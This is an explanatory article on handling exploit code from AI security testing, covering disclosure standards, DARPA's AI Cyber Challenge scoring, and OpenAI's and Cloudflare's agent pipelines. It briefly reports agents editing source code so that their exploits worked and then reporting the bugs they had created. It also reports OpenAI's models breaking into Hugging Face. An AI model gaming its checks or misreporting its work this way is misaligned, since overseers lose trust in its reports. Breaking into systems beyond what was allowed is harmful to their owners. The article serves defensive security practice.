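# Handling exploit code produced by AI security testing: hand-off, severity scoring, deletion and disclosure

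## What a proof-of-concept exploit is and how one is handled

A proof-of-concept exploit, or PoC, is code or input that triggers a vulnerability, proving that it is real. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone break its security. Security testers have long written PoCs to convince the people responsible for a program that a flaw is worth their time. AI agents now write them too. An agent is a language model connected to tools that run the commands it writes. The model reads each result and decides what to try next. Given a program to test, an agent can look for flaws and write a PoC for each one it finds. Someone then has to get the PoC to a person who can fix the flaw, judge how severe the flaw is, delete spare copies of the code and decide when to disclose the flaw publicly.

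### One finding, from first crash to released fix

In an invented example, a company's product depends on Quillpix, an open-source library that reads image files and that thousands of applications use to display pictures. The company has an AI agent test Quillpix in a sandbox, an isolated environment (often a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one) where the agent can run code without affecting the company's other systems. The agent feeds Quillpix one slightly damaged image after another, and on the second evening Quillpix crashes.

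At this stage the company has only a candidate, a suspected vulnerability that nobody has checked yet. By midnight the agent has written a short script that builds a different image, and when Quillpix opens that image, it runs a command the agent chose. The agent files the script, both images and a log of the crashes together. A candidate recorded with its evidence is called a finding, whether or not anyone has confirmed it.

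In the morning Ruth, an engineer on the company's security team, begins triage, which means checking whether the finding is real, new and serious, and deciding what to do first. She reproduces the crash on a clean machine, searches for earlier reports of the same flaw, and rates its severity, or how much harm it could do. The next step is the hand-off. Ruth sends the finding and its evidence through an agreed channel to a named remediator, someone who can fix the flaw. That would be a colleague for the company's own code, but for Quillpix it is a volunteer maintainer, whom she contacts at the private address the project publishes for security reports.

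Ruth and the maintainer agree to make the vulnerability public in sixty days. Telling the remediator privately first and the public later, on an agreed timetable, is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and the sixty days are the disclosure window. Ten days before the date, the maintainer warns the operating-system projects that ship Quillpix so that they can prepare updates. They accept an embargo, which means that everyone told early keeps the vulnerability secret until the set date. The maintainer tests the repaired library by opening the damaged image, which the library rejects without crashing. On day sixty the new version comes out with an advisory and a CVE, a public identifier for that one vulnerability.

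The flaw now has a fix, but most users do not have it yet. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, treats deployment as a separate last phase, after the public announcement. Until deployment is finished, the agent's script, which is still in the sandbox, works against every copy of Quillpix that lacks the fix.

### Why the same file helps the maintainer and the attacker

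The damaged image is more useful to the maintainer than pages of description. It crashes the old version but not the new one, which makes it a clear test of the fix. CERT/CC's *Reporter Vulnerability Response Process* lists PoC code or instructions among the contents of a good report, ideally with a suggested patch.

A working PoC spares an attacker the work of finding an input that reaches the faulty code, working out what the fault allows, and getting past the protections in modern systems. Someone who knows only that Quillpix mishandles certain images would still have to do all of this. For this reason, disclosure coordinators typically withhold the PoC even when they announce the flaw, as CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* explains. CERT/CC's *Request Guidelines* similarly advises reporters who cannot reach a vendor and decide to publish alone to give users enough information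 to protect themselves, but not "a full proof-of-concept that can be misused".

How much work a PoC saves an attacker depends on what it does. An input that crashes a program may prove very little. Stephen Sims writes in *AI Can Find Bugs, But Human Knowledge Still Proves Them*, an article for the security training institute SANS, that a crash may let an attacker knock a service offline, may open a path to running the attacker's own code, or may be a reliability bug that nobody can exploit. The agent's second image did much more than crash Quillpix, since it gained control of the program and ran a command.

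Even control may not give an attacker much by itself. Suppose a photo application runs Quillpix in a restricted process that cannot read the user's files. The attacker then needs a second exploit, against the operating system, to get out of that process. Exploits that work one after another form a chain. Chains complicate both severity scoring and hand-off. Each flaw might be rated moderate by itself, although the two together give the attacker control of the whole machine. The Quillpix maintainer also cannot repair the operating system, so Ruth would have to make two hand-offs, and neither remediator would need the other's half of the code.

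So a reporter should usually send the weakest PoC that lets the remediator find the fault and test the repair. The crashing image is enough for that, and the image that runs commands is needed only if the remediator doubts the severity. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave software suppliers similar advice in July 2026, in guidance issued with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) describes the ideal report as one with a minimised PoC, and tells suppliers to limit researchers who test their systems to the least exploitation that confirms a flaw.

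### What the standards ask of human testers

Whoever produces a PoC takes on three duties that predate AI: handing it to whoever will fix the vulnerability, scoring the severity so that they know how fast to act, and then deleting the code from the places where testing left it.

Two international standards divide the vendor's side of the work. The first, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), is usually called by its number, 29147, and covers receiving reports and publishing advisories. ISO confirmed it as current in 2024, and European standards bodies adopted the text unchanged as ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2020). The standard defines disclosure as first giving vulnerability information to a party believed not to have it, so Ruth's private message and each warning to an operating-system project already count as disclosures. It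 defines a reporter as any person or organisation that notifies a vendor or coordinator. A reporter needs no special qualifications and need not have made the discovery, so a company can report what its agent found.

The other standard, ISO/IEC 30111, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability handling processes* (2019), covers what the vendor does between receiving a report and releasing a fix. It requires vendors to keep an internal handling policy and recommends that the policy include safeguards against premature disclosure and a target schedule for fixes. The vendor's security response team should identify the division responsible for the product and pass the report to it confidentially, on a need-to-know basis. The standard covers flaws reported by the vendor's own staff as well as by outsiders, so it applies to a company testing its own code. Ruiz's *ISO/IEC 30111*,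 a summary for the security firm Fluid Attacks, quotes the factors that vendors may weigh in triage: potential impact, likelihood of exploitation and the scope of affected users.

*The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) gives more practical advice. CERT/CC has since turned it into a website and keeps revising it. In the web version, CERT/CC states that the guide is not a standard, only a record of what its staff have seen work and fail.

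CERT/CC's *Report Validation* recommends that analysts triaging a report presume it is credible and then look for reasons to disqualify it, since some wasted effort is better than a missed vulnerability. A PoC counts in a report's favour, while raw tool output counts against it. CERT/CC also separates the question of whether a vulnerability exists from whether it is as bad as the reporter claims, which reporters often conflate. Severity scoring addresses the second question, often using CVSS, which turns a vulnerability's properties into a number from 0 to 10.

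CERT/CC's *Operational Security* starts from the rule that the fewest people who can fix the problem should know about it. But too much secrecy can prevent a fix. The Traffic Light Protocol is a common scheme for marking how far recipients may share a document. Under its strictest label, the person who opens a report may be unable to show it to the engineer who would write the patch. CERT/CC recommends a looser label, TLP:AMBER, which permits need-to-know sharing within an organisation and with its clients.

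The same page warns that PoC attachments can damage the systems that receive them, and the warning fits Quillpix well. CERT/CC staff have seen webmail and ticketing software run into trouble when it automatically made thumbnails of images attached to reports of image-parsing flaws. Recipients should therefore make sure that nothing opens attachments automatically, and open them only in an isolated test environment.

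If each of *n* parties to an embargo leaks independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* uses a *p* of one in a thousand, which gives a 1% chance of a leak with ten parties, about 10% with a hundred and about 63% with a thousand. CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors of a severe flaw in the Apache Log4j logging software in 2021, and at the same rate a leak would be about 81% likely. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration, and real parties differ a good deal in how well they keep secrets, but adding parties still raises the risk. CERT/CC regards a short embargo as more reliable protection than a short list of recipients. CISA adds that attackers may discover an embargoed flaw independently before it is disclosed.

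In *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, SP 800-115), Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) tell testers to remove any tools they installed on a client's system, and any files those tools generated, when the test ends. They say testers should encrypt the sensitive data they keep, store it apart from everyday systems and restrict access to it. When nobody needs the data any longer, testers should destroy it by a method stronger than simple deletion. If the client ends outside testers' access to the data after receiving the final report, someone from the client's side should verify the clean-up.

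Scarfone and colleagues also advise testers to log every command, with its time and target, so that the client can tell the test from a real attack. But a complete log of a successful exploit contains most or all of the steps needed to repeat it, so deleting the exploit while keeping the log removes little.

### What changes when the tester is an agent

The number of findings goes up first. Sims describes bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reports, and maintainers facing a surge of AI-generated submissions that look polished and contain little evidence. Some arrive with a near-maximum CVSS score of 9.8 when there may be no vulnerability at all. Sims's remedy is to treat whatever an AI tool produces as a lead, and to promote it to a finding only after testing. (In the vocabulary used for Quillpix, Sims's lead is a candidate and Sims's finding is one that has passed triage.)

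PoCs can help reviewers cope with the flood of vulnerability reports. *Vulnerability Finding and PoCs*, a post from Johannes Kepler University (JKU) in Linz, argues that agents should supply working PoC code with every claim. A system can then run the code automatically and discard any claim whose PoC fails to trigger the bug, which spares human reviewers the false alarms. If the agent is wrong, the PoC does nothing and only energy is wasted, while a missed flaw leaves nobody worse off than before.

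JKU's argument seems right as far as it goes, but a PoC that reliably crashes a program may still have found only the kind of harmless reliability bug Sims describes, so a person has to look at the impact. The larger difficulty is that the argument covers the agent's mistakes but not the handling problem created by its successes, since every real flaw that gets through such a loop leaves a working exploit behind.

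The speed of AI testing matters mainly because an exploit can exist before anyone has decided whether to write one. A human tester who finds a crash can decide whether an exploit is worth the work, and may well report the crash and stop. In the Quillpix case, the exploit existed by midnight and Ruth first read about it in the morning. For those hours, the company held code that could be used to attack thousands of applications, and no employee knew. That delay is a minor concern with one finding, but with a long triage queue, working exploits may sit for weeks before anyone has chosen a remediator.

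When the agent wrote the Quillpix script, a copy also entered its context window. This is the text a language model works from each time it produces output, and it holds the model's instructions, the commands it has issued so far and their results. The window has a maximum length, so in a long session the software around the model may condense older text to make room. The condensed version can easily preserve the useful parts of the script, such as where the flaw lies and which approach worked.

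A new session normally starts without the previous session's context window. Many agents therefore have agent memory, which consists of notes, summaries or databases that the agent saves and reads again in later sessions. Memory lets an agent resume on Tuesday the work it left on Monday. With the same memory, an agent on a different assignment next month may load a note on how to take control of Quillpix.

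The sandbox stops running code from reaching other systems, but it does not delete anything. Operators often save a snapshot of a sandbox so they can restart it later with all its files in place. Several agents may also share a folder for their results. An agent's working context is everything it can read while running, including its context window, its memory, the test environment and any shared storage.

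By release day the Quillpix exploit, or a usable description of it, could be in all of those places. Ruth has one copy on her clean machine and another in her sent mail. The company's logs hold a transcript of the session, and the maintainer may have added the damaged image to the project's public tests to catch the flaw if it returns. SP 800-115's rule about removing tools and generated files assumes that the tester knows what those files are. But if an agent has paraphrased its exploit in a memory note, a search for the original script won't find that copy.

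## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: findings submitted as machine-checked packages

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H, to develop systems that could find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Written rules set the contents of every hand-off, and a server tested most hand-offs before any person looked at them. Ruth, by contrast, chose what to send the Quillpix maintainer, who had to read it to learn whether it was any good.

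Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final, and DARPA announced the results in August 2025. The seven systems worked unattended for about 143 hours on 53 tasks, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study by finalists and organisers. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credit. For most tasks, the organisers took a real project written in C or Java, planted flaws in a copy, and sent every system the source code, a deadline and harnesses, which are small programs that feed input to the part of the project under test.

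### What a system could submit

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines four kinds of scored submission, including the proof of vulnerability (PoV), the contest's name for a PoC. A PoV consists of an input, the name of the harness that should receive it, and the settings for building the program. The server ran the input through the harness and rejected the PoV unless it reliably caused a crash. Crashes caused by a fault in the harness earned no points. Systems did not have to take control of a program, so the contest required only the weak sort of PoC that a reporter should usually send.

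Each patch was a diff, a list of the lines to remove and add. The server applied the diff, rebuilt the project and ran its functional tests. After the deadline, the organisers ran the patched program against every known PoV for the same flaw, including those from rival teams and from the people who had planted the flaw, and the patch had to stop them all. This caught patches that blocked one particular input but left the flaw in place. The rules also banned patches that altered the tests or hid the flaw. For example, a system could not fix a program that released the same memory twice by removing every instruction that releases memory.

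Systems could also earn points by judging other tools' reports. Static analysers look for flaws in source code without running it, and many of their warnings are false. They commonly write their results in the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF), a standard from the standards body OASIS designed to let developers combine the output of several analysers. During the final, the organisers sent out 13 SARIF reports, eight true and five false, with no PoV attached. Each system could answer "correct" or "incorrect" and had to add a written justification. The scoring used only the verdict, and any text counted as a justification.

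Several teams used PoVs to assess the SARIF reports. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), the fourth-placed team's paper, describes checking whether the file and line in the report appeared in the crash record of a PoV the system already had. If that did not settle the matter, a language model compared the two descriptions. However, failing to find a matching crash does not prove a report false. Zhang and colleagues found that the winning system, which also relied on matching, never labelled a report incorrect and wrongly accepted two of the five false ones.

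The last kind of submission, a bundle, linked the others. Teams could use it to claim that a patch fixed the flaw behind a PoV, and that both concerned the flaw described in a SARIF report. The organisers checked that the patch stopped the bundled PoV, and that this PoV triggered the same flaw as a PoV they had withheld for that report.

The organisers also reviewed patches by hand after the contest, as *PatchIsland* (2026) notes, so a patch that passed the tests could still lose its points.

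### How the points worked

A PoV was worth up to 2 points, a patch up to 6 and a SARIF verdict up to 1. Each value shrank steadily to half as the deadline approached, according to a time multiplier:

τ = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time)

For a SARIF verdict, timing started when the organisers sent the report. A correct bundle containing a PoV and a patch earned half their combined value, plus 3 points if it also included the right SARIF report. If any link in a bundle was wrong, the bundle lost the 3 points and the rest of its value became negative.

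The total for each task was then multiplied by an accuracy factor, 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of counted submissions that were accurate. Suppose a system has twelve hours for a task and gets everything right:

| Submission | Time | Multiplier | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoV | Hour 3 | 0.5 + 9/24 = 0.875 | 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 |
| Patch | Hour 6 | 0.5 + 6/24 = 0.75 | 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 |
| Verdict on a SARIF report sent at hour 4 | Hour 6 | 0.5 + 6/16 = 0.875 | 1 × 0.875 = 0.875 |
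| Bundle linking all three | Before the deadline | None of its own | 0.5 × (1.75 + 4.5) + 3 = 6.125 |

The four add up to 13.25, and with perfect accuracy the system keeps all of it. If it had also sent four PoVs that crashed nothing, *r* would be 4/8, the factor 0.9375 and the score about 12.4. If it had instead sent no failed PoVs but put the wrong SARIF report in the bundle, the bundle would score −3.125, the sum would fall to 4, and with *r* at 3/4 the final score would be about 3.98.

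This system therefore lost more than nine points for one wrong link and less than one point for four worthless PoVs. Zhang and colleagues say the weights were meant to reflect how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste. That reasoning fits the bundle penalty, since a maintainer who trusts a wrong link may test a repair against the wrong bug. But a maintainer who found half of a reporter's submissions worthless would surely mark the reporter down by more than 6%. The contest could be lenient because a server discarded the bad PoVs.

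Duplicate PoVs carried no accuracy penalty, so teams had little reason to hold any back. After a crash disabled part of its system, the last-placed team, Lacrosse, produced more than 1,200 PoVs for a single planted flaw. This did no harm in a contest, but elsewhere someone would have to track down and delete all of those files.

### The results

The systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). (DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number.) In the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 37% and patched 25%. Patches took 45 minutes on average.

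Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won with 392.8 points. The security firm Trail of Bits came second with 219.4 and Theori third with 210.7. Theori was ahead of Trail of Bits before the accuracy factor reduced its score by 16.3 points. Zhang and colleagues trace the loss to bursts of invalid submissions on a few tasks. They attribute most of the gaps between teams to differences in reliability, because several systems stopped working partway through.

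The slides in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* define the average cost per task, about $152, as the cost of one successful PoV, patch, SARIF verdict or bundle, so a full set of four would cost about $600. The teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. Dividing that total by the 43 planted flaws they patched gives about $8,300 per flaw. This overstates the cost for a single system, because seven teams were searching the same code, but it is a useful check on the $152 figure. Trail of Bits (2025) put its cost at $181 per point.

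The automatic checks also let through some bad patches. Zhang and colleagues put the share of wrong patches at 16% for Team Atlanta and 21% for Trail of Bits, two of the more accurate teams. They then gave the same flaws to two general-purpose patching agents outside the contest. Experts reviewed the patches that passed every automatic test and judged 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's to be wrong. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, which no functional test had covered.

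### What the format leaves out

A contest package contains most of what a maintainer needs to reproduce a flaw and test a repair. It has no field for an owner, because every submission went to the same server. For a real flaw, someone has to work out which person or team can fix it, as OpenAI's internal programme had to do.

The package has no severity rating either. DARPA defined a vulnerability for the contest as anything that allowed a crash through a harness, and a PoV earned the same points whether the flaw could expose patient records or only close a program. A maintainer who received several packages would have to investigate each one before ranking them by CVSS or any other method.

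A system also could not mark a submission as confidential or propose a disclosure date, and the only deadline was the contest's own. Separate rules protected the code during the contest. *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's paper, describes systems cut off from the internet except for approved language models and the resources needed to build software. DARPA also barred teams from sharing data from a round until it had announced the final results. That ban protected the contest and ended with it, while the real flaws were still being disclosed.

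DARPA's guide has no rule for deleting PoVs. It required teams to record what they sent to language models and what came back, and it announced a plan to publish the contest's main materials. This is reasonable for planted flaws, which exist only in the contest's copies of the software, but these records and materials would be dangerous if they included a PoV for an unfixed flaw in a released program.

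SARIF fills some of these gaps. Its formal definition, SchemaStore's *sarif 2.1.0*, requires only a message for each result but allows proposed fixes, attachments, links to tickets, the time of first detection and a priority from 0 to 100. It can also mark where someone has removed sensitive text. SARIF's severity levels are coarser than most security teams would want. The Go library documented on pkg.go.dev (2021) lists them as none, note, warning and error, and "error" means only that the tool found a serious problem.

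SARIF has no standard field for an embargo or disclosure date, but users can add their own data in free-form properties. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) describes a system that looks for malicious instructions in files written for AI agents and stores a verdict, a score and a rationale in these properties. A reporter could store an embargo date the same way. However, if the recipient's software isn't built to read the date, it would ignore it and might copy the report into a ticket that hundreds of people can read.

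### How the real flaws reached maintainers

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. In the semifinal they found one in the SQLite3 database software, which DARPA (2024) said was disclosed under the SQLite project's guidelines. In August 2025 DARPA counted 18 such flaws from the final, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 across ten projects, 12 of them patched.

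Woeste's *Hack to the Future* gives another count, 27 candidates, and the fullest account of what happened to them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) brought in the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, where Woeste works, to manage disclosure. The fund chose a security firm, Ada Logics, to reproduce each candidate before anyone reported it to a maintainer. Ada Logics reproduced all 27 after several rounds of testing and discussion with the teams. In several cases the maintainers received a system's patch along with the report.

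Even then, some of the 27 did not count as security flaws. Maintainers had fixed some since the contest, and others fell outside what a project promises to protect against. Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, warns users to expect any kind of exception when processing a file, so its maintainers would not treat a PoV that causes one as proof of a vulnerability. The contest's server could confirm a crash, but it could not check whether the project's maintainers would consider it a security flaw. Woeste suggests that future systems check this in the project's documentation before reporting.

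Some bugs were fixed before the reports arrived. Woeste thinks this probably happened because teams gave their harnesses to the projects before triage had finished, and testing with those harnesses found the same bugs. This was a good outcome, but it also means that a harness can reveal much of a finding. Although a harness contains no exploit, it shows where to aim an automated search, so if one is published too early, an attacker could use it to find the bug just as a maintainer could.

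### What later tools kept

All seven teams released their systems as open source, but few outsiders could run them. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that the systems depended on cloud infrastructure that the organisers had since shut down. The winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines. OSS-CRS is a replacement framework that runs such systems on an ordinary server, and OpenSSF now hosts it.

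The framework keeps PoVs and patches as separate files and accepts SARIF reports as candidates to investigate. It drops the contest's scoring interface and has no equivalent of the bundle. Systems running together exchange results through a shared folder, which copies each PoV to all of them. This helps one system patch what another has found, but it also puts exploit code in every system's working context.

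Chin and colleagues used the framework to find ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects. They reviewed every patch by hand, reported each bug through the project's preferred channel, such as a private GitHub advisory or email, and withheld technical details until 30 days after a fix. None of these steps was part of the file format. When they wrote, maintainers had fixed three of the bugs, confirmed a fourth, and not yet responded to the other six reports.

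DARPA also paid the finalists to keep looking for flaws. By March 2026 they had found 83 in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000, Cybersecurity Dive reported. They had to change their tools to write reports that people could read, whereas the contest had required only data for a scoring program. FuzzingBrain, the fourth-placed team, reported 62 discoveries of its own and added the severity ratings that the contest had left out.

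SARIF is much more widely used than the contest's package, though it was already common before the final. Iranmanesh et al. (2025), in *ZeroFalse*, call it the de facto industry standard for static-analysis results and use it to pass warnings to a language model that filters out false ones. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) presents an agent that reads SARIF from any analyser and explains each warning to a developer. The agent keeps the analyser's original message beside the explanation so the developer can compare the two.

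## OpenAI's internal programme: from finding to owner to verified fix

In 2026, OpenAI declared an internal "code red" and put more than 250 people from its security, applied and research teams to work on vulnerabilities in its own systems. It had to work out who was responsible for fixing each flaw, which in a large company can take longer than the repair itself. Systems in the AI Cyber Challenge never had to do this.

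The sprint grew into a continuous operation that OpenAI calls its Defense Factory. AI agents find flaws, reproduce them, look up who owns the code and write patches, while people approve the steps with serious consequences. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles most of these tasks. The main account is OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing*, which the *Defense Factory playbook* condenses into slides for other companies. In *The Defender’s Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, explains the urgency by pointing to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He writes that the company had underestimated what its models could do.

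OpenAI also sells a product called Daybreak Defense Factory, so its account of the programme is partly advertising. OpenAI has published many of the skills involved, which are written workflows that an agent loads for a particular task. These cover approvals in more detail than the account of the sprint does, although OpenAI's internal versions may differ.

### The five stages

The loop starts with an inventory, since a company cannot send a flaw to the right team if it has lost track of the affected service. Agents take in cloud records, source code, deployment settings and service ownership data, then link each exposed endpoint (an address where a service accepts requests) to the code behind it and the team that owns it. They record any links they cannot make. OpenAI lists no human approval at this stage.

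Discovery uses that inventory, the source code, the security policy and a threat model, which describes who might attack a system and how. Agents scan the code and explore possible attack paths. Their findings go into a pool of candidate vulnerabilities, and existing vulnerability reports are added to it directly. OpenAI again lists no approval for this stage. The manual for its public scanning tools, *Codex Security plugin*, tells users to scan only code they have authority to assess and to keep the first scan read-only.

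Dynamic validation is the stage that produces working exploits. Agents receive the candidates and a runnable copy of the application. They reread the code and try to trigger each flaw in an isolated environment. A candidate becomes a validated vulnerability only if there is evidence that an agent reproduced it. A convincing argument from the source code is not enough. Disproved and inconclusive results stay attached to the finding.

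The agents then check for duplicates and prepare an entry for the issue tracker, the database where engineers list their work. A person must approve the entry before an agent writes it to the tracker. In the public version, OpenAI's *track-findings* (2026), the agent must first show the exact text. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security plugin changelog* (2026), the reviewer also sees who can read the destination, and Codex reads the ticket back afterwards to verify it. Checking who has access matters because a ticket with reproduction steps gives the exploit to everyone who can read it, which may include many engineers.

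Approval to write a ticket comes after the exploit exists. OpenAI's public guide *Triage a backlog* does advise an earlier check, in which users review proposed commands before validation runs, because validation may involve writing a PoC. But in the command-line scanner, according to OpenAI's package notes, an automatic reviewer handles such requests without prompting anyone. A company that scans this way can easily end up like Ruth in the Quillpix example, with a working exploit that no employee has read about yet.

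To find an owner for a validated vulnerability, agents consult ownership records, the issue tracker and workplace chat. The output is an issue with a named owner and the evidence attached. People handle the ambiguous cases. OpenAI adds that "assignment is not acknowledgment", so the named owner may not have noticed the issue yet.

Tessl's *triage-finding*, a copy of OpenAI's public triage skill, sensibly allows agents to suggest an owner only when local evidence makes ownership clear, such as a CODEOWNERS file listing who is responsible for each part of the code. A wrong guess wastes time and breaks the need-to-know rule in ISO/IEC 30111 by giving a working exploit to a team that has no use for it.

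Verified remediation begins with the assigned issue, the evidence and the repository's instructions. Agents write a patch and test it against a running copy of the service to check that the flaw is gone and normal behaviour is unchanged. A person reviews the patch, and someone with authority deploys it. The deployed service is then tested again, and the issue stays open if that test fails or is inconclusive. The finished output includes evidence of deployment and verification. In the public workflow, a person must also accept a confirmed finding for repair before an agent starts on the fix.

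OpenAI calls the final test a "proposed custom integration", so part of this stage was still a plan when it published. In its summary table, OpenAI promises a verified owner for every finding and an independent retest of every deployed fix, but this is better read as a goal.

This programme covers OpenAI's own code. Flaws in other people's software fall under a separate policy, the *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, under which a security engineer reviews automated findings before release.

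### What the figures measure

| Figure | What OpenAI counted | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 250+ people, 100+ service areas | The size of the sprint | The total number of service areas and the hours worked |
| 53 issues | Urgent or high-priority issues closed on the first day | How many were open, and how many of the fixes were live |
| 90.6% | Ownership assignments accepted after routing | The number of assignments and the earlier rate |
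| 37% | Findings identified as duplicates | The number of findings |
| 19.5% | Findings reproduced at runtime, meaning in running software | Whether the base includes duplicates and findings that agents could not test |
| 0.81% | False positives after dynamic validation | The number of cases, and who judged them false |
| 0.53% | Fixes rolled back | The number of fixes and how long OpenAI watched them |

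Without a total for findings, a reader cannot combine the percentages. If OpenAI had 2,000 findings, removing the 37% that were duplicates would leave 1,260. Agents would have reproduced about 246 flaws if the 19.5% refers to those 1,260, or 390 if it refers to all 2,000. The 19.5% could also refer to a much smaller set than either, because OpenAI began validation with selected services that it could run repeatedly.

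Some of the other 80.5% of findings were presumably false alarms, but others may have failed because a test environment lacked a component. OpenAI says it had to work through missing dependencies and settings before it could tell a finding that did not reproduce from a test that could not run properly. It does not say how many findings fell into each group, so outsiders cannot estimate how many were real flaws.

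The same gap limits what the 0.81% can show. A strict filter produces few false positives partly by rejecting real flaws whose exploits are hard to reproduce, and OpenAI does not report how often its filter misses real flaws. Cloudflare, which runs networks and security services for websites, declines to give a miss rate for its own system. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) explains that nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a real codebase to measure against. Cloudflare's engineers instead track whether repeated scans keep finding new bugs, which they do.

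There is also some doubt about what "false-positive rate" means here, though the result would be good under either meaning. In statistics it is the share of harmless cases that a test wrongly flags, but security engineers often use it for the share of flagged cases that turn out to be harmless. In the example with 246 reproduced flaws, two would be false under the engineers' definition. Under the statistical one, if about 1,000 of the 1,260 candidates were harmless, eight would be false, or about 3% of what the owners receive.

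The percentages imply minimum totals. A rate that rounds to 0.81% needs at least 123 cases, and one that rounds to 0.53% needs at least 187 fixes. But the 90.6% acceptance rate could come from just 29 acceptances out of 32 assignments. OpenAI probably made many more assignments than that, but the percentage alone is not evidence of it.

Acceptance is still a fairly good measure of routing, because the team that receives an issue usually knows whether it owns the code. It is a weaker measure of the agents' performance, because people resolved the ambiguous cases.

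OpenAI's agents wrote all the patches in its programme, and the 0.53% rollback rate is decent evidence that these patches rarely disrupted a service. The rate doesn't show whether they closed the flaws. Engineers usually roll a fix back because it has broken something, and a patch that leaves the flaw open may break nothing and so stay in place. In the AI Cyber Challenge, too, some wrong patches passed every automatic test. OpenAI's retest of deployed fixes checks whether the flaws are closed, but OpenAI gives no pass rate for it.

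Teams began work on urgent problems before the inventory and the ownership data were complete, so the 53 issues from the first day are probably better evidence of people clearing known problems than of how the finished loop performs. OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, a later version of the account, includes a chart of urgent and high-priority findings marked as done or resolved, and notes that this status does not prove anyone independently verified a deployed fix. The same caution seems to apply to the 53 issues.

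OpenAI says on its page that a technical blog post is "coming soon". The post could supply the missing totals, but it doesn't seem to have appeared by early December 2026. In November, OpenAI announced that its next sprint would include researchers from an outside company, Cathedral, who will use OpenAI's models to test its defences.

Cloudflare's discovery system produced 20,799 candidates from 128 repositories, and about 12,057 passed validation. Findings from another system brought the pool to 13,841. Cloudflare removed 5,442 as duplicates and set aside 1,154 as low-risk or filed against the wrong repository, which left 7,245 for its engineers. Duplicates made up 39% of the pool, close to OpenAI's 37%, even though Cloudflare's discovery system had already merged some duplicates.

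At Cloudflare, 58% of candidates survived validation, three times the share that OpenAI reproduced, but the two companies used different criteria. Cloudflare requires a PoC in the form of a test. The test must run against unmodified code because agents had edited the source to make their exploits work and then reported the bugs they had created. Such a test can exercise a small piece of a program, while OpenAI's agents had to reproduce the flaw in a running application. Reproduction in a running application is harder to set up, but it comes closer to showing that an attacker could exploit the flaw.

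Other companies mostly report fixes. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) counts 1,072 security bugs fixed in two releases of the Chrome browser, more than in the previous 23 combined. According to OpenAI's playbook, the financial technology company Ramp fixed about 100 issues in six days, with people reviewing the agents' changes. These numbers show that agents can greatly speed up repair, but not how much bad output people had to read. Brockman is concerned about that workload when he calls producing more findings that need human validation an "anti-goal".

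### Severity labels, duplicates and deployment

OpenAI's agents rated findings against a severity rubric, a written guide to how urgent each kind of flaw is. The early labels were too broad and varied with the agents' instructions, so rewording a prompt could change which flaws looked urgent.

OpenAI responded by putting the rubric and prompts under version control, with a numbered record of each change. It also built repeatable evaluations and recorded the priority that human reviewers expected for each finding, along with their reasons. After editing the rubric, a team can rerun the same findings and see which labels change. People still spot-checked the results. OpenAI's account does not include the rubric, so outsiders cannot tell whether a finding it labels "urgent" would get the same label at another company.

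Google had a similar experience with Chrome. It rewrote its severity guidelines to make them clearer and easier to apply automatically, and it lets developers change a rating they think is wrong. Letting developers override ratings seems worth copying, since the owner of the code may know about a protection that the agent missed.

OpenAI uses the label P0 in two different ways, which could confuse people. Its chart of completed repairs uses P0 and P1 for urgent and high-priority findings. In its public triage tool, P0 means only the most exploitable confirmed finding in the current batch, or the one most in need of review, so even a batch of trivial flaws can have a P0. OpenAI warns that this rank is not a severity score, but copying it into a tracker that uses P0 for emergencies could raise a false alarm.

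Duplicates caused enough trouble that OpenAI paused all routing until it could detect them better. It then resumed with a small batch that people had reviewed. The pause makes sense for both security and engineering, because five reports of one flaw may go to three teams, and each team then holds the exploit and may start writing its own patch.

Duplicates are hard to recognise because two reports can describe the same mistake through different files and symptoms. Cloudflare asks whether a single fix would close both. Having a model check every pair in a pool of 13,841 findings would take about 96 million comparisons. Ordinary code therefore lists possible duplicates for each finding, based on shared files, functions and unusual words, and an agent judges only those.

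A company using OpenAI's public tools has to do this step itself. The triage skill keeps apparent duplicates as separate results so that each can be traced to its source. The command that publishes a finished scan to Linear, a commercial issue tracker, creates a new ticket for every finding each time it runs, even if those tickets already exist.

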